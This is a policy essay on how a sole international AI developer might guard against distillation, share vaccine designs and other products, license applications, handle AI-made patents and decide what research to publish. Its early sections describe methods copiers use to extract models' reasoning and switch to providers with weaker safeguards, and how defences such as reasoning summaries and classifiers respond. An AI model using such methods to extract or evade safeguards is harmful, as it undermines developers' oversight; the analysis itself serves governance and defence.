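Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of false accounts. Anthropic can require users to verify who they are when it sees signs of resale or access from countries it does not serve. But the checks don't show who ends up with the answers. Anthropic believes SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors. A sole developer would face an even harder problem, because some of its customers would be governments. A ministry that ran a national helpline on the model would receive millions of answers lawfully and under its own name.

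Volume limits have a similar weakness. Ten million answers is about one for every person in Sweden, and a busy national health service could need that many in a few weeks. A cap low enough to stop a copier would also cripple a public service. The developer can instead look for patterns that suggest copying, such as many similar requests concentrated on a few valuable abilities. But this requires examining customers' traffic in detail, which governments would dislike for the same reasons they would dislike the logging rules that come with access tiers.

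Hiding a model's reasoning is the defence with the best reported results. Anthropic now shows Claude's users a summary of the model's reasoning and has added classifiers that block attempts to extract the full text. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 12 October 2026) estimates from early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent.

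The estimate rests on Anthropic's own measurements, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that it does not show whether copiers have moved to other providers. Even a 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 million exchanges from a campaign the size of Alibaba's. At 2,000 tokens each, that is 3 billion tokens, twenty times the largest budget in the *ReAD* experiments. Copying a frontier model presumably takes more tokens than an academic test, though.

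Copiers can also learn without the hidden reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, student models learned less from summaries than from full reasoning but still made clear gains. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to learn from the actions a model takes when it uses software tools. The developer cannot hide these actions from a customer who owns the tools.

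This defence also disadvantages honest users. A scientist or a court that wants to know how the model reached a conclusion sees only the summary. Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1 per cent, but if that applies to each request, a service handling a million legitimate requests a day could have up to a thousand wrongly blocked. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, so customers may pay for requests blocked by mistake. The company has also turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, and the revenue from them, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. If a sole developer did the same, its members would receive smaller dividends.

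The developer could also mark or alter its outputs. A watermark is a slight statistical bias in a model's choice of words that the developer can detect later. It might help prove that a suspicious model had learned from the developer's answers, but only after the copying, and rewriting the text could weaken it. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies also subtly change their responses to suspected copiers to make the data less useful. This would be very hard for an international organisation to do. A hospital wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it, and a member government that discovered the practice would have reason to doubt every answer it had received.

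Legal terms against copying are expensive to enforce. Anthropic's terms of service forbid copying, but its remedies against a company in another country are weak. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that current US export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. A treaty could make copying a breach by the state concerned, punishable by sanctions. The developer would then have to prove its case to other governments, probably by disclosing private customer records.

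One advantage of a monopoly over today's market is that copiers could not turn to a frontier competitor with weaker safeguards. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable 5 after safeguards spoiled the attempt, then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, whose protections it judged weaker. A sole developer would still have to protect its older models as well as its newest.

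### Why a compute threshold may miss it

Limits on training compute restrain copiers. A state that cannot train a large model has only a small or old one to use as a student, and the MATH results suggest that a weak student learns little about hard problems. Anthropic says that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips, so restricting chips limits copying as well as original training. A student is also unlikely to overtake its teacher by imitation alone. Copying therefore threatens the developer's revenue and its control over misuse more directly than it threatens the ban's other purpose of stopping anyone from pushing past the frontier.

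But distillation uses far less computation than the training that produced the teacher. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per weight for each token of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a student with 100 billion weights on the 20 billion tokens in the earlier example would take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. This is about 1/80 of MAGIC's threshold of 10^24 and 1/80,000 of Forethought's 10^27. A hundred modern chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, could finish the run in under four days. Inspectors looking for large data centres might easily overlook it.

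The student model's earlier training matters more than this final step, and neither threshold would remove existing models. SCSP reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 163 on Epoch's index and that Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights are public, scores 158. Anyone who had saved a copy of Kimi K3 before the ban could use it as a student afterwards.

A treaty could count all the computation that went into a model, including the training of the student model it started from. That would catch some copiers that split the work into small runs, but it would not cover copying without training. In *Artifact Distillation*, Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 solve practice problems and write down its procedures, which weaker models could then consult while answering new questions. The notes raised the average score of Qwen3.5-27B, an Alibaba model, from 0.730 to 0.800 across four tasks. On spatial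 reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.707 with notes, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.647 without them. These are modest gains on narrow tests, but the weaker models' weights never changed, so the copying used no training compute that a treaty could limit.

The remaining option is to give out fewer answers, which a sole developer could do by using its best model itself and delivering finished products.

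## Delivering finished products instead of model access

A sole developer could refuse all outside use of its best models and share only what it makes with them, such as drug candidates, recipes for new materials, crop varieties, harvest forecasts, engineering designs and software fixes. Because only its own staff would use the models, it would not have to sort customers into access tiers.

These products would need very different amounts of further work. A software repair works once the software's owner installs it. A forecast is useful at once but worthless a few weeks later. A crop variety needs field trials in local soil and several seasons of seed production. A drug candidate needs trials and may fail the first one.

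Hausenloy and his co-authors expect MAGIC's early results, perhaps a cure for cancer or a life-extending treatment, to give states a further incentive to join, since findings cost almost nothing to share. That is true of a vaccine design, but each dose costs money to make, keep cold and inject.

### From a design to a vaccination

Lassa fever, a viral disease that returns every year in West Africa, has no licensed vaccine. Suppose a sole developer designed one and gave the design away.

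Someone would first have to choose Lassa fever as a project. Drug companies have had little reason to work on it because most patients are poor, and a developer that paid dividends would have the same incentive to work on other diseases. The developer's scientists would then need virus samples and blood tests from survivors, mostly from Nigeria, Sierra Leone and their neighbours. A country with too few laboratories to collect samples might get a vaccine that works badly against its local strains.

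Hausenloy and colleagues propose that the organisation check that an output poses no safety risk before releasing it, but they do not say who would inspect outputs or what test they would use. A vaccine would be a difficult case because the finished recipe is probably harmless, but notes on the versions that the model rejected might show an expert which mutations help the virus escape immunity. Inspectors could withhold the notes, though drug regulators would want to see some of them. A state with no representative on the inspection panel might never learn that the panel had blocked a product the state needed.

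Trials have to take place where people catch the disease. Article 9 of the Pandemic Agreement, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in May 2025, commits governments to promote access to successful products for trial participants and for people at risk in their communities (WHO, 2025). The duty applies during international health emergencies, so it would often not cover a disease that comes back every year, and West Africans could take part in the trial and then have to wait for doses.

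Manufacturing is probably the step that excludes the most countries. A design specifies the protein but not the growing conditions, purification steps and quality tests that a factory learns by practice. Most factories are in places with steady demand. Of the about 760 million doses of seasonal flu vaccine used in 2022, 97 per cent went to high-income and upper-middle-income countries. The Pandemic Agreement (WHO, 2025) encourages the transfer of know-how only "as mutually agreed", so its owner can decline. According to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), this was the last point in dispute in the negotiations.

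Advance purchases can help. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, has reserved pandemic flu vaccine for Latin America and the Caribbean, and an Argentine company will make part of it. The arrangement relies on the region's steady yearly demand for seasonal flu vaccine, and a new Lassa vaccine would not have similar demand to support it.

Delivering vaccines requires refrigerators, syringes, trained staff and doses that have not expired. During Covid-19, rich countries bought enough vaccine to cover their populations several times over, and COVAX, the scheme meant to supply everyone else, could not make up the shortfall. A free vaccine design would have spared poor countries the cost of invention, but they would still have faced these supply and delivery problems.

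### AlphaFold's free predictions

AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that the MAGIC paper refers to, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The shape helps biologists work out what a protein does and where a drug might attach. Instead of waiting for requests, Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a European public institute for biological data, ran the model on most catalogued proteins and put the results online. Their AlphaFold Protein Structure Database opened in July 2021. According to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*, the sixth version contains 241,070,489 predicted structures. The database has more than 3.4 million users in 190 countries.

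Anyone may use the predictions in the AlphaFold database, even commercially, if they credit the source. Users can look up a single protein on the website. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bordin, 2026) explains that they can also get the data through file transfer, Google Cloud or an API. The API delivers stored predictions and gives no access to the model.

A shared database also needs upkeep. Between the fourth and sixth versions, its curators added 65.7 million structures and removed 39.3 million to match a newer catalogue of known proteins. Users still have to confirm a prediction in the laboratory before relying on it for work such as drug design.

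Google DeepMind published the code and weights of AlphaFold 2 as well as the database built with it, so AlphaFold is only a partial example of sharing products while keeping the model closed. A biologist whose protein was missing from the database could predict its shape herself, whereas MAGIC's members would have to ask the laboratory to do it.

Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to drugs and DNA, on narrower terms in 2024. At first it was available only through a free web server, with a daily limit on jobs and a ban on commercial use. Six months later Google DeepMind published the code, but it gives the weights only to academics who apply. It also forbids using the outputs to train similar models. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company, uses AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs.

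*Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) cites the free AlphaFold predictions as a sign that developers of highly capable AI may aim to share its benefits widely. AlphaFold 3 suggests that they share less when the output is close to something they can sell. A sole developer that had promised dividends to its investors would be tempted to share less each time it found a promising drug.

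### A guaranteed share of production

Flu vaccine is the best example of states bargaining for the physical product. Around the start of 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu to WHO's laboratories, objecting that foreign companies would turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's members adopted unanimously in 2011.

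Under the framework, countries send flu viruses with pandemic potential to a WHO network of laboratories, and companies sign contracts to use the material. According to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*, makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs promise to hand over a set percentage of their output in the next pandemic as they produce it. Poor countries would therefore get some doses at the same time as everyone else. Manufacturers that use the network also pay an annual cash contribution, part of which goes to preparing countries for a pandemic, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* progress report for 2024.

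*Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* (2026) calls the framework the only functioning global system of its kind for public health. Companies have signed agreements and paid, but there has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so no company has yet had to hand over vaccine while its own government wanted more.

The Pandemic Agreement would extend the idea to other diseases through an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. During a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its production. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these products by risk and need. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries have nearly half the world's people, so even the full 20 per cent would leave them well short of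 an equal share.

| | Influenza framework | Pathogen-sharing annex |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | WHO resolution, 2011 | Annex to the 2025 Pandemic Agreement, unfinished |
| Diseases | Influenza with pandemic potential | Pathogens with pandemic potential; members have yet to settle whether to exclude influenza |
| Share of output | About 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, from over 100 supply contracts covering various products | Target of 20 per cent of vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it donated |
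| Money | $350 million collected so far | Annual contributions, amount undecided |

The figures for the influenza framework come from WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the dispute over definitions.

Governments had planned to finish the annex by May 2026, but WHO (2026) announced that month that negotiators needed more time. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds will follow before the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The United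 States, which has many of the largest drug companies, took no part in the deal.

Much of the disagreement is about the conditions for accessing pathogen data. Rich countries want scientists everywhere to be able to use it quickly and easily. Poorer countries want firm guarantees of vaccines and drugs in return, and some would give access only to users who register and sign a contract, as KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains.

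A sole developer would have to make a similar choice about its designs. If it published the Lassa vaccine for anyone to copy, it could not require anything from manufacturers in return. If it instead released the design only under contract, it could demand 20 per cent of the doses for poor countries, and its bargaining position might be stronger than WHO's because nobody else would have the design. But to enforce such terms, it would have to keep the design secret or own rights to it.

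### Products compared with model access

Sharing finished products spreads less capability than sharing access to the model. Someone who receives a vaccine design cannot ask the model follow-up questions, and a single file is of little use for distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Large collections of outputs are more useful for training. For example, researchers have trained other protein models on AlphaFold's predictions. Some products also reveal the danger they are meant to remove. Attackers can compare a program before and after a security update, find the flaw, and use it against anyone who has not installed the update.

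Delivering finished products could be faster or slower than sharing the model, depending on the problem. A few hundred experts with the best model might design a vaccine sooner than outsiders who first had to pass vetting and learn the system. But all requests would go through one laboratory, so if two epidemics and a wheat disease broke out in the same month, the developer might have to delay work on one of them. By contrast, KBIA reports that Chinese scientists put the Covid-19 virus's genome in a public database in January 2020, which helped researchers elsewhere develop a vaccine quickly.

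Recipients would lose most of their freedom to choose which problems the models are used for. With API access, an irrigation authority can ask about its own river without persuading anyone abroad that the river matters. Commercial models below the compute threshold could answer many such questions, so the loss would be greatest for hard problems that only one country has.

Local skills would also grow more slowly. A ministry that receives a finished forecast learns to read it, but not to test a model and correct its mistakes, as programmers do when they build services on an API. Manufacturing is an exception, because a factory that makes a new vaccine also trains engineers and inspectors. WHO set up a programme in South Africa to pass on the technology for mRNA vaccines, the type that Pfizer and Moderna made for Covid-19.

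### The self-determination objection

GovAI defines technological self-determination as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs, without undue outside control. If a country received only finished medicines and seeds, its regulators would have to approve products without being able to examine how they were developed, and its best scientists would have good reason to emigrate.

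A country that relied on the developer's finished products would be open to much the same political pressure as one that relied on foreign API access. GovAI warns that withdrawing a promised benefit could leave a country more vulnerable than it was before the promise, because the country will have made plans that rely on the benefit. GovAI also expects that AI could erode poorer countries' advantage in labour-intensive work. Cheap goods made abroad from the sole developer's designs might also put local firms out of business, including those that could have built up a domestic industry.

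Precious Matsoso, who co-chaired the Pandemic Agreement negotiations, similarly says in *Pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest* that going back to "the same handful of countries" for vaccines is not resilience. With a sole AI developer, countries would depend on one organisation instead of a handful of suppliers.

In one respect, however, finished products leave the recipient less exposed than model access does. A supplier can end API access in an afternoon, but nobody can withdraw a vaccine design that a country already has and can manufacture.

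The main reply to the objection is that a developer can offer both products and limited access. Nigerian scientists could receive the Lassa vaccine design along with supervised use of a narrow model to adapt it to local strains. The developer would keep riskier biology in the laboratory but could offer an ordinary API for agriculture and engineering. If a system like Fable 5's diverted biologists' questions to a weaker model, they could still use a vaccine design that the developer had made and checked. GovAI considers AI applications for development goals low-risk enough to fund now, while governments negotiate more ambitious schemes.

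The combination would answer much of the complaint about skills, but the developer would still decide who got supervised sessions and on which subjects.

### Who would choose the problems

If states received only products, they would compete to have the developer work on their problems. Hausenloy and his co-authors do not say who would choose the projects. Their examples, cancer and longevity, have wide appeal but matter most to countries with ageing populations. In Forethought's design, voting power depends on investment, and none of the nine founding members is in Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

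The AlphaFold database's managers faced a small version of this choice in March 2026, when they added predictions of protein complexes (proteins joined together). EMBL-EBI (2026) announced the release with the words "You asked, we listened". The release covered 20 of the most studied species and the germs on WHO's priority list. Scientists tend to study the species that funders pay for, so a list based on demand will largely repeat past spending. WHO's list partly corrects this because it ranks pathogens by their threat to public health.

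A sole developer could similarly reserve part of its capacity for problems that an outside body ranks, perhaps according to the years of healthy life lost to each disease. Malaria would rank high under that rule, but Lassa fever, which kills far fewer people, might never reach the top.

Letting states nominate problems would give small countries a better, though still small, chance. If the developer ran 100 large projects a year and reserved 20 for nominations, each of 190 states would get a turn about once every nine and a half years. Neighbours with the same diseases or crops could pool their turns, so a group of ten West African states could expect about one project a year.

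## Ownership of inventions and licences to build applications

A sole developer has to own a vaccine design before it can give the design away or attach conditions to it. Its work would produce four kinds of property: model weights, training methods, outputs and applications. Whoever owns the weights decides who may run the model. Training methods are the know-how used to produce the weights, such as code, recipes for preparing data and techniques that save computation. Outputs are whatever the model produces, from a paragraph to a molecule. Applications are products that firms build around the model using their own code, customer data and regulatory approvals.

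A single product can involve all four. Suppose a firm in Nairobi sells clinics a program that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The program is the firm's application, but it sends each image to the developer's model, whose abilities come from the developer's methods. The reading the model returns is an output. If the model detects a new sign of early tuberculosis in the firm's images, both the firm and the developer could claim the discovery.

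Forethought's draft treaty gives the organisation the intellectual property in all its work, including the models. The organisation would therefore own the weights and the methods, and the Nairobi firm would probably keep the program, but the treaty does not settle who owns the new sign of tuberculosis. AI companies today generally let customers own the answers they receive. A sole developer could do the same, while still forbidding customers to train other models on those answers.

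Transferring the organisation's rights to a private company would be a major decision requiring two thirds of the votes. According to Forethought's summary of the plan, two thirds of the founding members must also agree. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so any four could block a transfer, even if together they held only 7 or 8 per cent of the equity.

Read literally, the rule might require governments to vote on even an ordinary licence, such as one for a start-up in Nairobi. It would be more sensible for them to vote once on a standard licence and let staff grant it. Royalty rates are not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could set them alone, as it could set the price of access.

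### Inventions without a human inventor

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention, usually for 20 years. The right first belongs to the inventor, who normally passes it to an employer. Stephen Thaler, who credits several inventions to an AI system he calls DABUS, has asked patent offices around the world to accept the system as the inventor. The main offices have all refused, but they disagree about how much a human must contribute to count as the inventor.

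The American test is the strictest. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) requires a person to have conceived the invention, meaning they had a specific solution in mind, not just a goal or research plan. The office treats AI as a tool like laboratory equipment, even when the AI generates ideas. Crowell & Moring's *AI And Inventorship In The U.S* (2026) confirms that this was still the position in late November 2026. The law firm warns that someone who gives an AI a broad objective and adopts its solution should not assume they are the inventor.

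Europe is more lenient. In February 2026 an EPO Board of Appeal held in *T 0528/25* that an inventor must be a person with legal capacity, but reasoned that developing an invention with AI always takes some human input. An applicant can therefore, in principle, name a person whose contribution helped to cause the invention. The board cited a German ruling that the type or intensity of the contribution is not decisive, and a Swiss ruling that accepted Thaler as the inventor because he had supplied data, trained DABUS and recognised that its results were patentable. Thaler still lost before the board because he had named himself as inventor but added a statement that DABUS conceived the invention, and the board found the two irreconcilable.

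China's revised patent examination guidelines, in force since January 2026, define an inventor as a natural person who made a creative contribution to the substantive features of the invention, and forbid applicants to list an AI or a false inventor (China IP Law Update, *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination*, 2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that only "civil subjects" can hold an inventor's rights under Chinese law, and an AI system is not one.

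Suppose a scientist at the sole developer asks its model for a Lassa vaccine, and the model designs hundreds of proteins, tests them in simulation and picks the best. Under the American test she contributed only a goal, so the developer might get no valid patent. In Germany, she or the engineers who trained the model could probably count as the inventor. In China, the answer would depend on whether choosing the problem and approving the result counted as a creative contribution. An American factory might then be free to copy a design that a German factory had to license.

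The developer might not discover the problem for years, because none of the three offices routinely checks who really made an invention. The question usually comes up when a competitor challenges the patent, and Mondaq's *AI And Patentability* predicts more such challenges as AI systems work with less human direction. A sole developer's patents would be easy to challenge, because it would be well known that models did most of its research, and its logs would show what each scientist had typed.

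The developer could ask its scientists to do more of the inventing. Novak Druce Carroll's *AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) advises companies to keep dated records of what each person and the AI contributed, but adds that documents cannot replace human conception. Slowing research so that a person can have the idea first would also waste much of the model's value.

Alternatively, the developer could keep designs secret and license them by contract. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and competitors can often work out a design by analysing the product once it is on sale. Member states could instead create a new right in the treaty for inventions made by the developer's models. This would restore the developer's power to demand a share of vaccine doses from manufacturers, at least within member states. Some poorer countries might prefer to have no such right, so that their factories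 could copy the designs for free.

### How other organisations divide the rights

The original Intelsat did almost the opposite of what the draft treaty proposes. Under its operating agreement, Intelsat acquired only the rights it and its members needed, and contractors kept ownership of their inventions. Intelsat could see these inventions without paying and could authorise members and firms in member states to use them. Use was free for Intelsat satellites and their ground stations, but for any other purpose the user had to agree fair and reasonable terms with the owner.

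This arrangement suited companies that wanted to sell the same technology elsewhere. If it applied to a sole developer, contractors such as Anthropic or OpenAI could end up owning the training methods, and perhaps the weights, of the most powerful models in the world. Forethought therefore has good reason to reverse it. But its draft doesn't cover methods that the contractors developed before they signed, which would be among their most valuable contributions.

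ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in France, has rules for companies' inventions and trade secrets in an annex to its treaty (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006). A company keeps its earlier inventions, but if it builds them into ITER's equipment, the other members can generally use them free of charge in publicly funded fusion research. Trade secrets get more protection. The ITER Organization may use them without payment to build, run and repair the reactor, but other members may have to pay for a licence or buy the finished part. Fusion for Energy, the agency that buys Europe's share of the equipment, writes these duties into its contracts. A similar rule would let a sole developer use a contractor's secret methods without giving them to every member.

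The ITER Organization owns its staff's inventions. It must license them to members free of charge for fusion research, and for commercial fusion on terms no worse than it gives anyone else. It can revoke a commercial licence only if the user breaks the contract, and it cannot revoke a research licence. Firms from non-member states can get licences only under rules that the members adopt unanimously.

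All the licences also continue after a member withdraws. This is reasonable for a fusion reactor, but under a training ban a state could join, get a licence to the developer's training methods, leave and use them in a forbidden training run. A sole developer would want that licence to end on withdrawal, though a licence for an application that reads X-rays could safely continue. The state's engineers would still know the methods after the licence ended, which is one reason not to share them.

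In 1993 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, put the software of the World Wide Web, which its staff had invented, into the public domain. Anyone could then build a browser or an online shop without asking CERN's permission or paying it. A sole AI developer could do the same with harmless software tools, but it would lose the power to impose safety conditions or collect royalties on them.

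The Medicines Patent Pool, set up in 2010 with United Nations backing, limits its licences by territory instead. It obtains licences from drug companies and passes them on to makers of generic drugs, who may sell only in the countries each licence lists. Pfizer's 2021 licence for its Covid-19 pill, Paxlovid, covered 95 countries with about half the world's population. Drug companies are more willing to agree because they keep the rich markets to themselves. Countries slightly too rich to be included lose out, as Brazil and Thailand did under Pfizer's licence.

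### A licence to build an application

No published design for a sole developer includes an application licence, but these precedents suggest what one might look like. Two example cases are the X-ray firm in Nairobi and a German bank that wants the model to assess loan applications.

A firm would first have to apply for a licence. Under Intelsat, each state designated a body, usually a telecommunications operator, to handle requests to use the satellites and answer for users' compliance. Under a similar arrangement, Kenya's designated body could check a Kenyan firm's registration and vouch for the firm, so the developer would not have to judge small companies in 190 countries. But a government could block firms that belonged to its opponents, so applicants would also need a way to apply directly to the developer.

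The licence would then list the permitted uses. The firm could look for tuberculosis and other named diseases, and the bank could assess loans and detect fraud. Neither could resell raw access to the model or train another model on its outputs. Forethought's draft includes a promise to compliant non-member countries that nobody will use the organisation's AI to persecute people in their territory, and the developer could require the same of its licensees.

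Safety conditions would differ by use. The firm would test its program on Kenyan patients with confirmed diagnoses and have a clinician check positive results. The bank would test for unfair treatment of particular groups and have a person review refusals. The developer would also need obligations, such as giving warning before it replaced the model, because the firm's program might then no longer perform as it did when the medical regulator approved it.

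The fee is harder to set. A percentage of sales would work for the firm but not for the bank, which uses its application only internally. A charge per use works for both, and the developer can count the requests itself. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| | X-ray firm in Kenya | Bank in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Use in a year | 500,000 scans | 2 million loan applications |
| Value of the application | $1 million in sales, at $2 a scan | $10 million in staff time saved |
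| Royalty at one price for all, 50 cents a use | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Royalty at prices that vary with national income | $10,000, at 2 cents a use | $1 million, at 50 cents a use |

At a single price the firm would owe a quarter of its sales and might well close. At the lower price it would owe 1 per cent, and the developer would give up at most $240,000 from a total of $1.25 million. The rate should depend on where the patient or borrower lives, since otherwise the bank could route its loan applications through a subsidiary in Nairobi to get the lower rate. If the firm won a contract with a hospital in Munich, it would pay the German rate there. A German competitor could also sell in Kenya at the Kenyan rate, which would be good for patients but not for the local firm.

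Some precedents would prevent this. Intelsat's rule of equal prices everywhere would rule out the lower Kenyan rate. A clause like ITER's, which promises members terms at least as good as any outsider's, could let the bank demand the Kenyan price if Kenya were not a member. The charter would instead have to promise every applicant the same price schedule, with prices varying only by income and type of use. How to divide the royalties among the members is a separate decision.

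An auditor would check what cannot be learned from the request logs, such as whether a clinician looks at the positive results. The auditor should not work for the developer, because the auditor would see the firm's confidential data and the developer might sell a competing product.

The developer would also need the power to end a licence. ITER's rule allows this only for breach of contract, which protects a firm that has invested in its product. But the developer might discover that the model misreads children's X-rays, through no fault of the firm. It would need to be able to suspend the service immediately, give its reasons and offer an older model in the meantime.

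Finally, the firm could appeal. Intelsat sent legal disputes to a tribunal of three, whose decisions were binding. Each side chose one member, and the president came from a standing panel of eleven experts. But only states, their designated bodies and Intelsat itself could be parties, so the Nairobi firm would have had to persuade Kenya's designated body to bring the case. Each side normally paid half the costs, which could easily exceed a $10,000 royalty. Appointing the tribunal could take 100 days, and it could not order temporary measures before then. A clinic cannot wait that long for its X-ray reader, so a sole developer's tribunal would need someone on call who could restore service within days.

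### A supplier that competes with its customers

With no rival supplier above the compute threshold, the sole developer could damage a licensee simply by treating someone else better.

Firms in the host state would probably benefit first. In Forethought's design, the United States would hold half the computers, and the contractors might be American companies that already sell software. Their staff would know what a new model could do months before a firm in Nairobi did. Intelsat's members had a related dispute over who won equipment contracts. INTELSAT's *Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969) record a Polish observer's complaint that countries unable to supply equipment "pay twice" for the late development of their industry. India had proposed technical assistance as compensation.

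The developer might also copy its licensees' applications. It would see their requests, so it could tell which applications were succeeding and how they worked. Amazon faced a similar complaint from independent sellers on its website, and in 2022 it promised the European Commission not to use their private data to compete with them. A very capable model would make copying easier, because it could write most of a competing program.

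The simplest remedy is an equal-terms rule like ITER's. ITER's members must also keep records of the licences they grant and let other members see them, which would help to expose a secret discount. But the rule covers only what is in the contract, so the developer could still favour one licensee by giving it early information about a new model or sending its best engineers to visit. The developer could also launch its own X-ray reader and pay no royalty on it.

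To deal with that, members could put the developer's own applications into a separate arm that paid the published prices and could not see other firms' traffic. But the payments would stay within the organisation, so the arm could sell its X-ray reader at a loss until the Nairobi firm closed, while the organisation as a whole made money from access fees. The governments on the board would be poorly placed to object because they would receive the dividends.

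A complete ban on making applications would be easier to enforce, but it would stop the developer from supplying finished vaccines and seeds, which are among the safest things it could share. Members could instead allow it to make only products that no licensee offers, but firms and the developer would then argue over whether, for example, a new tuberculosis test was a different product from a licensee's.

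An arbitration panel could settle such arguments if it could obtain the evidence. Intelsat had to give its tribunal any information the tribunal required. A sole developer might refuse to hand over logs by claiming they would reveal dangerous capabilities, and the panel would need experts with security clearance to judge whether that was true. A ruling against the host state's firms would also depend on that state's willingness to enforce it.

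These protections could weaken if members later voted to pass the organisation's rights to a company. When Intelsat became a private company in 2001, governments kept a small body, ITSO, to look after the frequencies and orbital positions that the company used but that belonged to all the member states. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) describes the loss of several positions in the past few years. Members had amended their treaty to protect these assets in case the company gave them up, misused them or went bankrupt. Four days before the amendment took effect, the national authority responsible for the position at 177 degrees east asked for that position to be cancelled.

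A sole developer's charter could provide from the start that rights return to the members if a company breaks its obligations. That would work for patents and licences, which exist only because the law recognises them. It would be much harder with model weights, because the company could return them and keep a copy.

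## Publishing research or keeping it secret

Patents and licences restrict what people may do with an idea that is already public. They would do little to protect a training method, because a state secretly training a forbidden model would not apply for a licence. The sole developer could protect such knowledge only by not publishing it. But if it kept everything secret, it would withhold much of what its members had joined for. Its charter would therefore need different rules for different kinds of knowledge.

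| Kind of knowledge | Who gains from release | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific results obtained with the models | Scientists, patients and firms everywhere | Usually nobody, but potentially millions in fields such as virology |
| Safety research | Anyone who builds or runs a model, including companies below the compute threshold | Everyone, if a safety method also makes models more capable |
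| Evaluation results, meaning tests of what a model can do and how it fails | Members, regulators and users | Users, if the results reveal how to defeat the safeguards |
| Training methods | Companies and universities that build smaller models | Everyone who relies on the ban |
| Weights | States that want to run the model without the developer's permission | Everyone who relies on the ban, and victims of misuse |

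The developer could publish some evaluation results, such as a model's scores, and withhold the test questions and any attacks that worked. Even a score carries some risk. If it showed that a model could design a working pathogen, thieves would know which model to steal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made similar distinctions in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected greater openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the longer term, he argued, openness about source code and science could shrink the leading developer's advantage until it could not adopt any safety measure that slowed it down without losing its lead. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good for present and future generations.

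Bostrom's main argument against publishing concerns competing developers, so it would no longer apply if a ban ended the race between them. The case for keeping training methods secret therefore depends on how well governments can enforce the ban. Published methods would add little danger if inspectors could find every large cluster of chips, but if they missed some, a better method might be enough for a hidden cluster to produce a forbidden model.

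### CERN, MAGIC and the atomic bomb

CERN's founding convention, signed in 1953, requires that the results of its work "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". The same article bars CERN from military work, which made the promise easier to give. Readers of its papers also can't build a rival to its 27-kilometre accelerator without spending billions, whereas a programmer can try a new AI training method on whatever chips she has. However, under a 2020 policy, CERN's largest experiments begin releasing their data about five years after collecting it, which gives the teams that ran them time to analyse it first.

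Hausenloy and colleagues propose strict secrecy for MAGIC. Its scientists would work in separate groups, each knowing only its own part of the research. They would undergo strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and promise not to join similar projects after leaving. Even the signatory countries would see only the findings that MAGIC had vetted.

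As evidence that such secrecy can work, Hausenloy and his co-authors cite the Manhattan Project, which the US military kept secret from the public although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied it. This is a discouraging precedent for a sole AI developer, which would mainly need to keep its methods from states.

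The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, revised in 1954, restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on making nuclear material or using it to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Lawyers call this "restricted data" born secret, because the law covers it even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author said he had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

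A treaty could make training methods born secret too, so a university that discovered a shortcut would have to report it and keep it confidential. But the ban would still allow research on small models, and thousands of people could independently discover the same shortcut.

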